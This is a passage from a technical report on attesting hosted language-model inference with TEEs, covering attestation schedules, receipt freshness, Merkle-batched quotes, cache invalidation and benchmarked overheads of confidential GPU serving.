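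P = [C(M−t, k) / C(M, k)]^r,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Qwen3-8B, with 36 layers, four altered and four checked per round, the chance of escaping one round is 61%. Over 1,000 tokens, or ten rounds, it falls to 0.7%. An attacker who altered only one layer would escape all ten rounds about 31% of the time. An answer of 250 tokens gets only two rounds, which four altered layers would survive 37% of the time, and an answer under 100 tokens might get no check at all.

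AttestLLM would need changes before a hosted service could use it. It relies on the device's operating system to report changes to the model's memory, which is how it detects an added LoRA adapter, but a user of a hosted model has to assume that the host's operating system is hostile. Its watermarks also change the weights and therefore their digest. A GPU server could keep the random sampling without the watermarks by periodically hashing a few layers and adapter slots in GPU memory and comparing the hashes with the manifest. The formula for P would still apply, but the Arm measurements are a poor guide to how much these checks would slow a data-centre GPU.

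## Choosing how often to attest and what evidence to cache

A receipt can cite an attestation quote that the server requested seconds or months earlier. Servers reuse quotes because requesting one from the hardware takes longer than signing with a key already in memory. The operator has to decide how old a quote may become, and the client has to decide which verification results it can cache.

### Four schedules

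| Quote requested | What a passing check establishes | What could have changed since | Who supplies the nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| At boot | Approved software on genuine hardware created the signing key at startup | An intruder may have taken over the software or stolen the key, or the chip maker may have revoked the firmware | Nobody outside the server |
| Per session | The approved environment was still running when the session began | The same things, since the session began | The client or a verifier |
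| Per batch | The hardware signed a digest that covers this response and others | The running software, between loading and this response | Each client, inside its own entry in the batch |
| Per response | The hardware signed a digest that covers this response alone | The running software, between loading and this response | The client, with its request |

With a boot quote, every client gets the same evidence. According to Tsyrulnikov, a receipt citing such a quote shows that a key bound to an attested workload signed the claims, but not that the inference ran when the server captured the evidence. Any nonce in the quote is older than the client's request, so the client can't tell whether the attested machine is still running.

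A session quote solves this with a new nonce. The client can choose the nonce in the background-check model but, as Intel's *Attestation patterns* explains, not in the passport model. An IETF draft on certificate requests (2026) describes another option, in which the verifier copies the nonce from the evidence into its result and the relying party checks it.

Batch and per-response quotes cover the answers as well as the signing key, which limits what an intruder can do with a stolen private key. Under the boot and session schedules, the intruder can sign false receipts on any computer for as long as clients accept the key. If clients also require a hardware quote covering each answer, the intruder has to run code inside the approved environment to forge a receipt. A new quote for the same key doesn't protect against theft, so the server should generate a new key whenever it requests a new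 session quote.

### New quotes with old measurements

Suppose a server boots at 09:00 and a client asks for a quote at 15:00. The processor copies the current values of its measurement registers into a new quote and signs it, without hashing the server's memory again. MRTD still describes the virtual machine as the hardware built it at 09:00, and the runtime registers hold whatever the software has recorded since. If an intruder took over the inference engine at noon without triggering a new measurement, the 15:00 quote would contain the same measurements as one from 11:00.

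A new quote does add some current information. It contains the client's nonce and whatever the software has just written in the report data. It can also show changes made below the virtual machine since it started, which a boot quote can't show. Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) lists one TDX security version for when the virtual machine started and another for now. The two differ if the operator has updated Intel's TDX software while the virtual machine was running.

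The model's digest goes stale in the same way. If a server computed the digest at startup and copied it into a new quote for each response, the hardware would be signing a measurement made hours earlier.

The measured code has to establish the digest again to make it as fresh as the quote. It can check which adapter is in use by reading the label of the GPU slot at each generation step, as described earlier, but to check the weights themselves it would have to hash at least a sample of GPU memory. Few services will do this for every response. A receipt format could therefore usefully record when the code last hashed the weights, but AIR has no field for this.

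### Cohere's sessions

Cohere's encrypted service attests each session, using different methods on AMD and Intel machines. Both versions use Oblivious HTTP, an encryption scheme that lets a load balancer forward a request without reading it.

On AMD, Cohere's customer-side proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the server's public encryption key. The server rotates this key, so the proxy has to repeat the challenge at least once per rotation.

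On Intel, the server keeps renewing a token from Intel Trust Authority. According to Intel's *Relying party integration guide* (2023), a nonce from the service is valid for 120 seconds, which limits how long the attestation can take. The token has a separate expiry time, which is 300 seconds after issue in Intel's sample. A customer who receives a token just before it expires is relying on evidence at least five minutes old, and possibly seven.

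When a deployment has several replicas, Cohere allows only those that pass the same attestation policy to serve encrypted traffic. That is enough to protect the prompt, but it doesn't show which adapter the answering replica held.

### Proof-of-Guardrail: a quote for every response

For *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that attests each response. A guardrail is software that screens what an AI agent reads, writes or does. The system lets a developer keep an agent's instructions private while proving that a public guardrail screened the agent's answer.

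The guardrail runs inside a wrapper program in an AWS Nitro enclave. The hardware measures the wrapper, and the developer then loads the private agent into it. For each user input x, the wrapper runs the agent, obtains a response r, and requests a new attestation document containing

d = Hash(x, r).

The user recomputes d, checks Amazon's signature and compares the measurement with the published wrapper. Jin and colleagues tested this by changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a byte of the document (100 trials) and the response (100 trials). Verification correctly failed every time. Each document took about a tenth of a second to produce, while the agent took seconds to answer.

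The formula has no separate nonce. The input can serve as one, but only if nobody has sent the same input before. If two people ask the same question, a dishonest developer can give the second person the first person's answer and document. A user can prevent this by adding a random string to the question.

The version that Jin and colleagues put on Telegram, a chat service, leaves x out of the hash. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token, and the agent replies with an attested "No" and some advice. The document covers the reply but not the question, so a dishonest developer could obtain an attested "Yes" to a harmless question and present it as the answer to this one.

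Proof-of-Guardrail also shows the problem of old measurements. The enclave's measurement covers the wrapper and guardrail but not the agent, and in the experiments the agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside API. The developer could change the agent's instructions between two answers, and both documents would contain the same measurement. The wrapper's public code determines which API it calls, and the wrapper could check the API's certificate. The user would then know which company supplied the text, but not which weights that company ran.

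### One quote for many responses

A server can cover a batch of responses with one quote by using a hash tree, the structure Tinfoil uses to check weights. In the research design TME, each party's query and output become one leaf of the tree, and a single hardware quote covers the root.

An inference service could instead use the hash of each signed receipt as a leaf. For four receipts with leaves L1 to L4, the server computes

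root = H(H(L1 ‖ L2) ‖ H(L3 ‖ L4))

and puts the root in the report data of a new quote. With invented, shortened digests, the tree looks like this:

```
                 root 61fa
               /           \
          3e6c               b204
         /    \             /    \
   L1 5a10  L2 c3f2   L3 08be  L4 97d1
```

The server sends the third client the quote and two digests, `97d1` and `3e6c`. The client then makes four checks:

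1. It hashes its own receipt and gets `08be`.
2. It hashes `08be` with `97d1` and gets `b204`.
3. It hashes `3e6c` with `b204` and gets `61fa`.
4. It confirms that the quote is valid and contains `61fa`.

If someone changes the third receipt after the hardware has signed, the first check gives a different leaf and the last check fails. The client learns nothing about the other three exchanges. It sees the digest `97d1` but can't test guesses about the fourth client's receipt, because that receipt contains a random identifier. TME suggests salting each leaf for the same purpose.

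The number of extra digests grows slowly with batch size. A batch of 1,024 responses needs ten per client, or 320 bytes. The wait grows faster. At 50 requests a second, four responses arrive in 80 milliseconds, but 1,024 take about 20 seconds. The client can read the answer before then, because the server can send the signed receipt at once and the batch proof later. The server should also close a batch after a fixed time, so that clients don't wait too long for it to fill when traffic is low.

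The receipt has to cite the earlier quote that binds the signing key, because the batch quote doesn't exist yet when the server signs. AIR v1 has no field for a batch proof, so the server has to deliver the proof separately. TME uses a nonce from one verifier for the session, but unrelated customers don't share a verifier, so each customer's nonce should go in that customer's receipt, where the root also covers it. The server should hash leaves and inner nodes with different prefixes to prevent anyone from presenting an inner node such as `3e6c` as the leaf for a response.

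### AIR's freshness rules

IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* gives three ways to show freshness: synchronized clocks, nonces and epoch IDs. AIR uses the first two and adds duplicate detection.

**Timestamps.** A client that checks the time accepts a receipt only if

now − max_age ≤ iat ≤ now + clock_skew,

where `iat` is the time in the receipt. With a maximum age of 300 seconds and an allowance of 30 seconds for clock differences, a client checking at 09:10:00 accepts times from 09:05:00 to 09:10:30. Because the time comes from the server, a compromised server can sign receipts with future times and release them later. Tsyrulnikov therefore says that a timestamp alone shows "recentness, not freshness".

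The nonce has to be 8 to 64 bytes long, contain at least 64 bits of randomness, and come from the party checking freshness. A nonce that the server picks does not protect against replay.

On TDX, this nonce has to match the one in the quote, so a client can't use a different nonce for each question unless the server requests a new quote each time. The client can get a similar effect by putting a random value in an unused field of the request, if the service hashes the whole request.

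**Duplicate detection.** Every receipt has a unique 16-byte identifier, `cti`, and a client can reject any receipt whose identifier it has already seen. It needs to remember each identifier only until the timestamp check would reject the receipt anyway, which is 330 seconds with the limits above. At 50 responses a second, that is 16,500 identifiers, or 264 KB.

Duplicate detection only catches receipts that the same client has seen before. If a gateway sells one stored answer to two customers who asked the same question, neither sees a duplicate, and only a nonce or a random value in the request would reveal the reuse. AIR requires at least one of a nonce or duplicate detection before a client may claim that a receipt proves TEE provenance, and using both adds little overhead.

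**Sequence numbers.** Tsyrulnikov forbids clients to rely on AIR's sequence number alone to defend against replay. The number returns to its starting value when the server restarts, so a low number may belong to a genuine new receipt. A compromised server can also write any number. A gap may mean that a receipt is missing, but it isn't a reason to reject the next one.

Epoch IDs would help clients that don't trust the server's clock. A trusted party publishes a new marker at intervals, and evidence that contains a marker can't be older than that marker. IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026) defines the marker formats. Every client can use the same marker, which would suit batch quotes, but AIR v1 has no field for it.

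All these checks serve the client at the time of the request. An auditor who examines a hospital's receipts a year later didn't issue the nonces, so they can't infer freshness from them. Tsyrulnikov suggests addressing this with an outside log that signs each receipt with its own timestamp.

### What to cache, and who can keep it

| Item | Who can store it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' certificates | Client, verifier or cloud operator | Until they expire, unless revoked |
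| Revocation lists and firmware status | Client or verifier | Until the next update is due |
| Approved measurements and policies | Client or verifier | Until the publisher replaces or withdraws them |
| Appraisal result, such as a token | Client, and the server in the passport model | Until its expiry time |
| Bound public key | Client | Until the appraisal result behind it expires |
| Digest of the weights | Server, in protected memory | While that copy stays loaded |

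An untrusted party can safely store certificates, because any change to them breaks a signature. Microsoft, for example, directs requests from Azure's library for Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE, to its own service instead of Intel's certificate cache. Revocation lists need more caution, because an operator can't alter one but can keep serving an old list that doesn't mention its own revoked machine. A client that treats the operator as an adversary should fetch the list directly, or at least check its date.

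A certificate's expiry date is a poor guide to how long to trust it. In Intel's sample result for two NVIDIA GPUs, the certificate chain for each GPU's report expires on 31 December 9999, while the certificates for the driver and firmware reference values expire in late 2027. In practice, the GPU's own certificate will stop being used only if it is revoked, so the client or verifier has to keep checking its revocation status.

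A client should also check a token's contents before caching it as a pass. Intel issues a token even if the server fails some of the customer's policies, unless the request requires them to match. The sample token in Intel's documentation has a valid format and a passing GPU result, but it also lists the platform's status as `OutOfDate`, along with six security advisories. The cached entry should include the policy's hash as well as its identifier, because an administrator can change an Intel policy without changing its identifier.

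An expired token is still useful as a record because an auditor needs to know whether it was valid when the server signed the receipt. The client should therefore archive the token and receipt together. Intel also has a tool that checks whether genuine, unmodified Trust Authority software issued a token, and Intel says the tool works for up to two years after the token is issued. An organisation that must keep medical or legal records for longer should run the check within that time and save the result.

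### What must invalidate an entry

A restart clears the server's protected memory, including the signing key. The client has to discard the cached key and appraisal result, though it can keep the chip makers' certificates. The server has to hash the weights again before it issues receipts.

**A key rotation** has the same effect on the cached key, but the client should archive the old public key to check old receipts. It should accept the new key only after appraising a quote that binds it.

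**A change of adapter or weights** affects different entries depending on where the service records the digest. If the digest is only in the receipt, the cached quote remains valid and the client only needs the new digest. If it is in the report data or a runtime register, the server must request a new quote. If it is in the measured boot configuration, as at Tinfoil, new weights require a restart, which invalidates everything listed above.

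When a firmware version is revoked, the client should discard every appraisal result for it, including those that haven't expired. Intel compares firmware with its latest data each time it appraises a platform, but a stored token doesn't change, so a client that relies only on tokens won't learn of the revocation until it receives a new token.

Servers don't usually announce these events to every client, so the first sign is often a receipt whose signature doesn't match the cached key. The client should then fetch new evidence, appraise it and check the receipt again. If the receipt still fails, the client should reject the answer.

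### When the verifier is slow or down

A session schedule depends on the verifier at every renewal, and composite attestation depends on both Intel's service and NVIDIA's. Intel warns that the nonce may expire before the attestation finishes if NVIDIA's service is slow. The retry then has to start with a new nonce and a new quote. Intel also recommends giving Trust Authority a customer key for NVIDIA's service, because NVIDIA may throttle requests without one.

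The best preparation for a verifier outage is to renew tokens early. If a server replaces a five-minute token after 150 seconds, it has another 150 seconds to retry before clients notice. It should wait longer after each failure and vary the delay, so that a large fleet doesn't overload the recovering verifier. Using Intel's local GPU verifier also removes one remote call.

If the verifier is unreachable, a client can keep using a cached result until it expires, but it shouldn't extend the expiry time. The operator may control the network, so if clients accepted unverified answers during an outage, the operator could disable attestation by blocking the verifier. A client can use a second verifier if it chose that verifier and its policy in advance.

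After expiry, a client's next step depends on why it is attesting. A client that wants to keep its prompts secret has to stop sending them, because it can't take a prompt back. A client that only wants to know which model answered can collect a quote with a new nonce, save the raw evidence beside the answer and have a verifier appraise the evidence later. Until then, the client should treat the answer as unverified.

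### How many responses one token covers

A token that lasts 300 seconds covers 15,000 responses on a server that handles 50 requests a second. Here is how the schedules compare on that server, assuming it has been running for 30 days:

| Schedule | Quotes in five minutes | Responses that rely on one quote |
|---|---|---|
| At boot | 0 | 129.6 million so far |
| Every five minutes | 1 | 15,000 |
| Batches of 100 | 150 | 100 |
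| Per response | 15,000 | 1 |

If the chip maker revokes the server's firmware just after Intel issues a token, as many as 15,000 responses could go out before the next appraisal reveals the problem. The average is 7,500 if the revocation comes at a random moment. Both numbers grow in proportion to the interval between appraisals. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, Confidential Space fetches its default token every hour. At the same response rate, an hourly token would cover 180,000 responses.

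The last row isn't practical with a remote verifier. Intel limits Trust Authority's API to 1,000 requests per five minutes, and one appraisal per response would need 15 times that many. One appraisal per batch of at least 15 responses would fit within the limit. Clients that appraise quotes themselves aren't subject to the limit.

### Choosing a schedule

A rough calculation shows how the cost of an error should affect the interval W between quotes. Let a be the cost of producing and appraising one quote, R the number of responses per second, and c the loss from one bad response. Let λ be the rate of events that a new quote would reveal, such as firmware revocations. On average, RW/2 bad responses go out after each event, so the total cost per second is

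a/W + λRcW/2,

which is lowest when

W = √(2a / λRc).

With invented figures of one cent per quote, 50 responses a second, a loss of ten cents per bad response and one event a year, W is about 355 seconds, or six minutes. Raising the loss a hundredfold, to $10 per bad response, cuts W to a tenth, or about 36 seconds. Nobody knows λ well, so the square-root relationship is more useful than the exact number. The calculation also ignores intrusions that leave the measurements unchanged, which more frequent attestation won't detect.

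How often the artifacts change mainly affects where to put the digest, because even a quote every second won't identify an adapter that the server picks for each request.

| | An error costs little | An error costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts change only at releases | Attest each session, renew the evidence every few minutes to an hour, and request a new quote at each release | Attest in small batches, and hash the weights again at intervals |
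| Artifacts change daily or per request | Attest each session, and put the adapter's digest in every receipt | Attest in small batches or per response, with the digest that the engine read during generation |

A drafting assistant with one fixed model belongs in the top left. The hospital's drug-dose questions belong in the bottom right, because the company updates its medical adapter and a wrong dose can injure a patient. At 50 questions a second, the hospital's supplier would probably have to use batches. A specialist service that answers a few questions an hour could request a quote for each one.

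## What confidential serving and per-response signing cost

A service that issues hardware-backed receipts has to run the model on a confidential VM and a confidential GPU, which can slow every answer. It also has to request quotes, get them appraised and sign a receipt for each response. Signing adds very little overhead. Confidential mode reduces throughput by about 1% to almost 40%, and software accounts for most of that variation.

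### Signing a receipt

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* compares two ways of attesting TME's answers on the TDX and H100 machine described earlier: a new hardware quote, or a signature from an attested key inside the TEE. In an application where several parties ask questions about a private document, hardware quotes added 0.07–0.13% to the run time, and in-TEE signatures added 0.003–0.005%.

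Overhead percentages would be higher for a hosted chat service, because TME's runs can take much longer than a plain answer. The paper measures overhead against TME's whole run inside the TEE, so the baseline may include TME's privacy check and some rewrites. The three models took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question. The check adds 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite, if needed, adds another 29.4 seconds.

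Times in milliseconds avoid this problem. The paper gives them for its second application, the comparison of private lists. Hardware attestation took 9.2–10.9 ms per party with two parties and 6.1–6.6 ms with six, since the parties share some of the quotes. Here is what those times would mean for a plain two-second answer:

| Method | Time per party | Share of a two-second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware quotes | 6.1–10.9 ms | 0.31–0.55% |
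| In-TEE signatures | 0.42–0.62 ms | 0.02–0.03% |

These shares are several times the published ones but still small. In the least favourable reading, the first application's percentages refer to a run of about 41 seconds that includes a rewrite. In that case, 0.13% of the run is 53 ms, or 2.7% of a two-second answer. The in-TEE signatures take about 2 ms, or 0.1% of the same answer.

One measurement in the paper doesn't fit the others. When the team varied the size of the lists, it attributed 7.2–8.5 ms per party to the in-TEE key, more than ten times the earlier figure. Each party needed about two attestations in that test, so each attestation took roughly 4 ms. A hardware quote took about that long in the other runs, so the attribution to the in-TEE key is probably a mistake. Even if it is correct, signing would take only about 0.4% of the time for a two-second answer.

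A separate implementation supports the lower figure. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes receipts for AI agents' actions, and these receipts use the same COSE_Sign1 envelope as AIR. Creating a receipt, encrypting its contents and adding it to a log takes about 0.45 ms of processor time in total, and checking one takes about 0.28 ms. AIR receipts need neither the encryption nor the log, so they should take less. A server that signs 50 receipts a second at 0.5 ms each uses 2.5% of one processor core and no GPU time.

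Gateways also add latency. The attested relay in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* adds a median of 5.7 ms to a small request. About 2 ms of that comes from running in a TEE, since the same program adds 3.7 ms outside one. In paired tests with streamed answers, the first token arrived 19.5 ms later. In Guan's benchmark, an AEX gateway took 0.95 ms to verify a request that two intermediaries had changed and signed. Guan ran each scenario 20 times on one machine and describes the benchmark as a sanity check.

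### Requesting and appraising quotes

The time needed to generate a hardware quote depends heavily on the machine. TME's figures imply 4 to 5 ms per quote. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) reports about 50 ms for a TDX attestation on Google Cloud and about 1.1 seconds on a server the researchers set up themselves, over 500 runs. They suggest that caching and other differences in host configuration caused the gap.

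This difference is decisive for a service that wants a quote for every response. A two-second answer would take about 0.2% longer at TME's speed, 2.5% longer on Google Cloud and 55% longer on the researchers' own server. If the researchers' server made one quote at a time and handled 50 responses a second, each quote would have to cover at least 55 responses for the server to keep up. An operator should therefore time quotes on its own machines before choosing between batch and per-response attestation.

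A session quote also has to go to a verifier, usually with GPU evidence. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI workloads on confidential CPUs and GPUs, measured this process for TDX and one H200 GPU. Collecting the evidence, sending it to the verifier and getting the result back took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. It would probably take longer in production. There was no network delay in the test because the verifier ran on the same host and had Intel's certificates in its cache. The test also skipped the check of the quote's signature, because the processor was a pre-production model, and skipped GPU measurements that the verifier didn't recognise.

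None of these studies timed a call to Intel Trust Authority or NVIDIA's hosted attestation service. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* used NVIDIA's service to check a GPU but didn't record how long the call took. In its tests, requests to the attested service took 0.23 to 0.27 seconds longer than the same inference run directly inside the VM. The requests came from outside the cloud, so some of that time is ordinary network delay. The difference was almost the same for models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and in a related test the inference itself ran at normal speed.

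Clients can check evidence themselves quickly. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) reports 95th-percentile times of 4.8 ms to verify an AWS Nitro attestation document and 4.0 ms to set up the encrypted session. The client does both once per session. The model behind the paper's gateway took about 1.3 seconds to start replying.

### Early measurements of confidential GPUs

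*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely cited benchmark, suggested that confidential mode also added little overhead. It tested the H100 and H200. On an H100 answering one request at a time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated 6.9% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode, and the time to the first token rose by 19%. A 70-billion-parameter model showed almost no slowdown.

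The result for the large model needs some caution because the model generated only 2.5 tokens per second, far below what users of a commercial service would accept. At that speed each step takes 400 ms, so a delay of a few milliseconds is negligible. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, since they came from Phala and io.net, which both sell confidential inference, and from Fudan University, and io.net helped fund the work. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), an academic study with funding and hardware from Intel, found a similar loss of 4–8% on the H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew.

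Newer tests on the same generation of GPU found larger losses. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on Google Cloud for Anonym, part of Mozilla. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but these are percentages of confidential-mode throughput. As percentages of normal-mode throughput, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%. The first token took 22% and 28% longer in confidential mode, respectively.

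Wang and colleagues also found that a confidential server can reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, confidential throughput stopped rising at 32 requests, while normal throughput rose until 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. An operator who measured the loss only at light load would buy too few GPUs. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point.

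*EnclaveX* reports an even larger gap on an H200 with Llama-3.1-8B, with a throughput overhead of 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64. The time between tokens rose by 73.9% and 35.2%, respectively. Those increases are consistent with the throughput figures only if the latter also use the confidential result as their base, so throughput probably fell by between 26% and 39%.

### Why confidential mode slows a server

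The GPU computes at almost full speed in confidential mode. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300, a GPU from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. The delays arise when the CPU and GPU communicate.

Normally, a GPU reads data straight from the CPU's memory. It can't read the protected memory of a confidential VM, so the encrypted data has to pass through a shared buffer. Yin and Wang found three consequences:

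1. Each copy to the GPU has a setup cost of roughly 330 microseconds, even if it contains only a few bytes.
2. Copies from the same program context have to queue. Sixteen parallel streams of small copies finished no sooner than one stream doing the same work.
3. Copies that are supposed to run in the background make the CPU wait.

This slows inference engines because they make many small copies. For every token, the CPU sends the GPU new index values and reads back the selected token. To save time, vLLM prepares the next step while the last result is still being copied back. In confidential mode the copies can't overlap, so this technique saves no time and adds some work.

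Confidential mode reduced vLLM's throughput on the B300 by 13.0% to 27.6%, depending on the model. In one profile, a single type of small copy took 44 times as long as usual and accounted for nearly all of the slowdown. Throughput fell by only 1.1% in a test that limited the server to 1.19 requests per second, because a lightly loaded server has spare time to make up for the delays.

The relative loss is larger on faster GPUs because the computation takes less time but the copies take just as long. With the same software and workload, the loss was about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell card, and about 26% on the B300. This is one reason the 2024 Hopper results are a poor guide to current hardware.

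Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put more of the blame on commands than on copies. The CPU has to send the GPU an encrypted command for each small program it should run, and they measured an extra 12 microseconds per command on a B200. If a step normally takes time t and involves n commands, the share of throughput lost is

loss = nδ / (t + nδ),

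where δ is the extra time per command. In their vLLM test, t was 4.51 ms and n was about 185. The formula gives a loss of 33%, and they measured 33.5%. With more requests in a batch, t grows but nδ stays the same, so the loss shrinks. At t = 22 ms it would be about 9%.

The two explanations partly conflict. In Yin and Wang's profile, each step took 8.7 ms longer in confidential mode, and 185 commands at 12 microseconds each would explain only a quarter of that. They report that launching GPU programs one by one slowed both modes equally. The teams used different GPUs, models, batch sizes and versions of vLLM, so both could be right about their own setup. They agree that the GPU's arithmetic isn't causing the slowdown and that an engine should avoid waiting on copies.

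### How much tuning recovers

Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34–39% with unmodified SGLang and 1–3% with a well-configured version. They made two main changes. First, they recorded each step as a CUDA graph, which lets the CPU start a whole sequence of GPU programs with one command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Second, they moved the reading of finished tokens to a separate CPU thread so the main thread could continue.

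Their headline comparison isn't entirely like for like. The 34–39% figure comes from an 8-billion-parameter model, while the near-zero result on one GPU comes from a 72-billion-parameter model, where fixed delays matter less. But they also report that the second change cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 ms to 5.63 ms, matching normal mode.

Yin and Wang got part of the way with one vLLM flag, which turns off the overlapping of steps:

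| Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 | Tokens per second | Loss against normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mode, default settings | 4,522 | – |
| Confidential mode, default settings | 3,550 | 21.5% |
| Confidential mode, overlap off | 4,104 | 9.2% |

They estimate the remaining overhead of confidential mode at about 1%, because an ordinary server with the same flag reaches 4,153 tokens per second. An operator moving from an ordinary server without the flag would still lose 9.2% of throughput, because that server benefits from the overlap.

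A small patch did better at high load, closing about half of the gap between confidential and normal throughput. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised confidential throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 in normal mode. Yin and Wang say the patch closes up to 92% of the gap, but their table doesn't support this, since 92% is the patched throughput as a share of normal throughput. Most of their B300 figures, including these, come from single runs because they had the machine for a limited time.

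Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably gains if customers believe the overhead is low. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which has little reason to exaggerate the loss but benefits from showing that it can be fixed. The low overhead results also depend on patches that neither SGLang nor vLLM included by default in June 2026, when Asad and Grunseid wrote, so customers can't assume that a provider has applied them.

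With every result converted to a share of normal throughput, the studies compare as follows:

| Study | GPU | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama-3.1-8B, one request at a time | 6.9% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Models that fit on one GPU | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15–17.5% |
| *EnclaveX* | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, batches of 1 to 64 | Probably 26–39% |
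| Yin and Wang | B300 | Four models, default vLLM | 13–27.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Larger models, tuned software | 1–3% |

### Models on several GPUs, or on none

Confidential mode adds further overhead when a model is spread over several GPUs, because Blackwell GPUs in this mode encrypt the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid found that this reduces the bandwidth of NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, by 10–18%. The effect on throughput depends on how much the GPUs communicate. For MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs also delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so using fewer made sense regardless of confidential mode.

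Those low figures apply to answers of 2,048 tokens. When Asad and Grunseid shortened the answers to 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14.4%. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, and a short answer spreads that overhead over fewer tokens. Each test was run only once, with a margin of about two percentage points, but the trend is clear. Services that give short answers, such as classifiers or the hospital's drug-dose model, are likely to see losses at the high end of the range.

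No one in this group measured a model split across several servers, where the loss could be much larger. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second normally, because all the data has to pass through the CPUs.

An operator could avoid confidential GPUs by running the model on the CPU inside the confidential VM, which leaves only one kind of evidence to check. Few services will do this with larger models because it is slow. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, an 8-billion-parameter model took 15.1 seconds per answer on the CPU and 0.41 seconds on an NVIDIA H20 in confidential mode. The paper recommends the CPU for work that can wait, such as drafting minutes, and for interactive use of very small models.

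### Swapping models and loading adapters

Confidential mode adds the most overhead when moving weights onto the GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested a server with one H100 that switched between three models of 16 to 27 GB. They sent it a mixture of requests for 20 minutes at a time and loaded each model when its turn came.

Throughput was about 31–41% lower in confidential mode than in normal mode. With a 40-second deadline, the server answered half of its requests in time in confidential mode and 70% in normal mode. With an 80-second deadline, it answered more than 90% in time in both modes. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to encrypting and decrypting the weights as they load.

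Better software can also recover much of this. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights take up 59 GiB, onto a confidential B300. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by setting up eight program contexts in advance and copying through all of them at once. But a server that issues receipts also has to hash the weights, unless it already holds a verified copy in protected memory. At the speeds reported earlier, hashing this model would take between one and a half and four minutes, far longer than the faster transfer.

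Adapters transfer to the GPU much faster than base models because they are smaller. The adapters used with TME have 2.1% as many parameters as their base model, or about 336 MB for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Yin and Wang measured CPU-to-GPU transfer speeds of 11.3 GB per second in confidential mode and 55.5 GB per second in normal mode. At those speeds, the adapter would take 30 ms to transfer in confidential mode and 6 ms in normal mode. A 16 GB base model would take 1.4 seconds in confidential mode.

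The number of copies could affect copying time more than the adapter's size does. This kind of adapter has two small matrices for each of seven weight matrices in every layer, or 504 in a model with 36 layers. If the engine copies each one separately, with 330 microseconds of setup per copy, the setup alone takes 166 ms. Packing them into one buffer first would almost eliminate that setup time.

Hashing the adapter takes longer still, a little over a second at TME's speed. It is therefore best to hash each adapter once, keep the verified copy in the confidential VM's memory, and send it to the GPU from there when a request needs it. A hundred such adapters would take up about 34 GB. Each load then takes 30 to 200 ms and no longer depends on the disk being trustworthy. The transfer may also delay other requests, because it shares the same queue. When Yin and Wang had a server restore 1.1 GiB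 of cached data for each request, the first token took 935 ms in confidential mode instead of 405 ms. Turning off vLLM's overlap reduced the confidential-mode time to 413 ms.

These are estimates, since none of the studies loaded adapters onto a confidential GPU. They suggest that swapping adapters won't cause the heavy losses that swapping whole models does, provided that most requests use an adapter that is already loaded.

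### A budget for one service

Suppose the company with the legal and medical adapters runs an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU and keeps both adapters loaded. The server produces ten responses a second, each of which would take two seconds in normal mode. It restarts once every 30 days, renews its attestation every five minutes and signs every receipt with a key inside the TEE.

If the number of requests in progress stays the same and throughput falls by a share L, a response that took t seconds takes t/(1 − L). The budget then looks like this:

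| Cost | When it occurs | Average per response | Added to a two-second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing the base model and both adapters | 61 s at each start | 0.002 ms | 0.0001% |
| Attesting the CPU and GPU | 1.16 s every five minutes | 0.39 ms | 0.02% |
| Signing the receipt | Every response | 0.5 ms | 0.025% |
| Confidential mode, tuned (L = 1–3%) | Every response | 20–62 ms | 1–3% |
| Confidential mode, as on Google Cloud (L = 15%) | Every response | 350 ms | 18% |

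Even with good tuning, confidential mode adds more than 20 times as much overhead as the other three items combined, and about 400 times as much if it reduces throughput by 15%. A service that needs 100 GPUs in normal mode would need 102 or 104 after tuning, or 118 with a 15% loss. Attestation doesn't delay any answers, because the server can renew it in the background.

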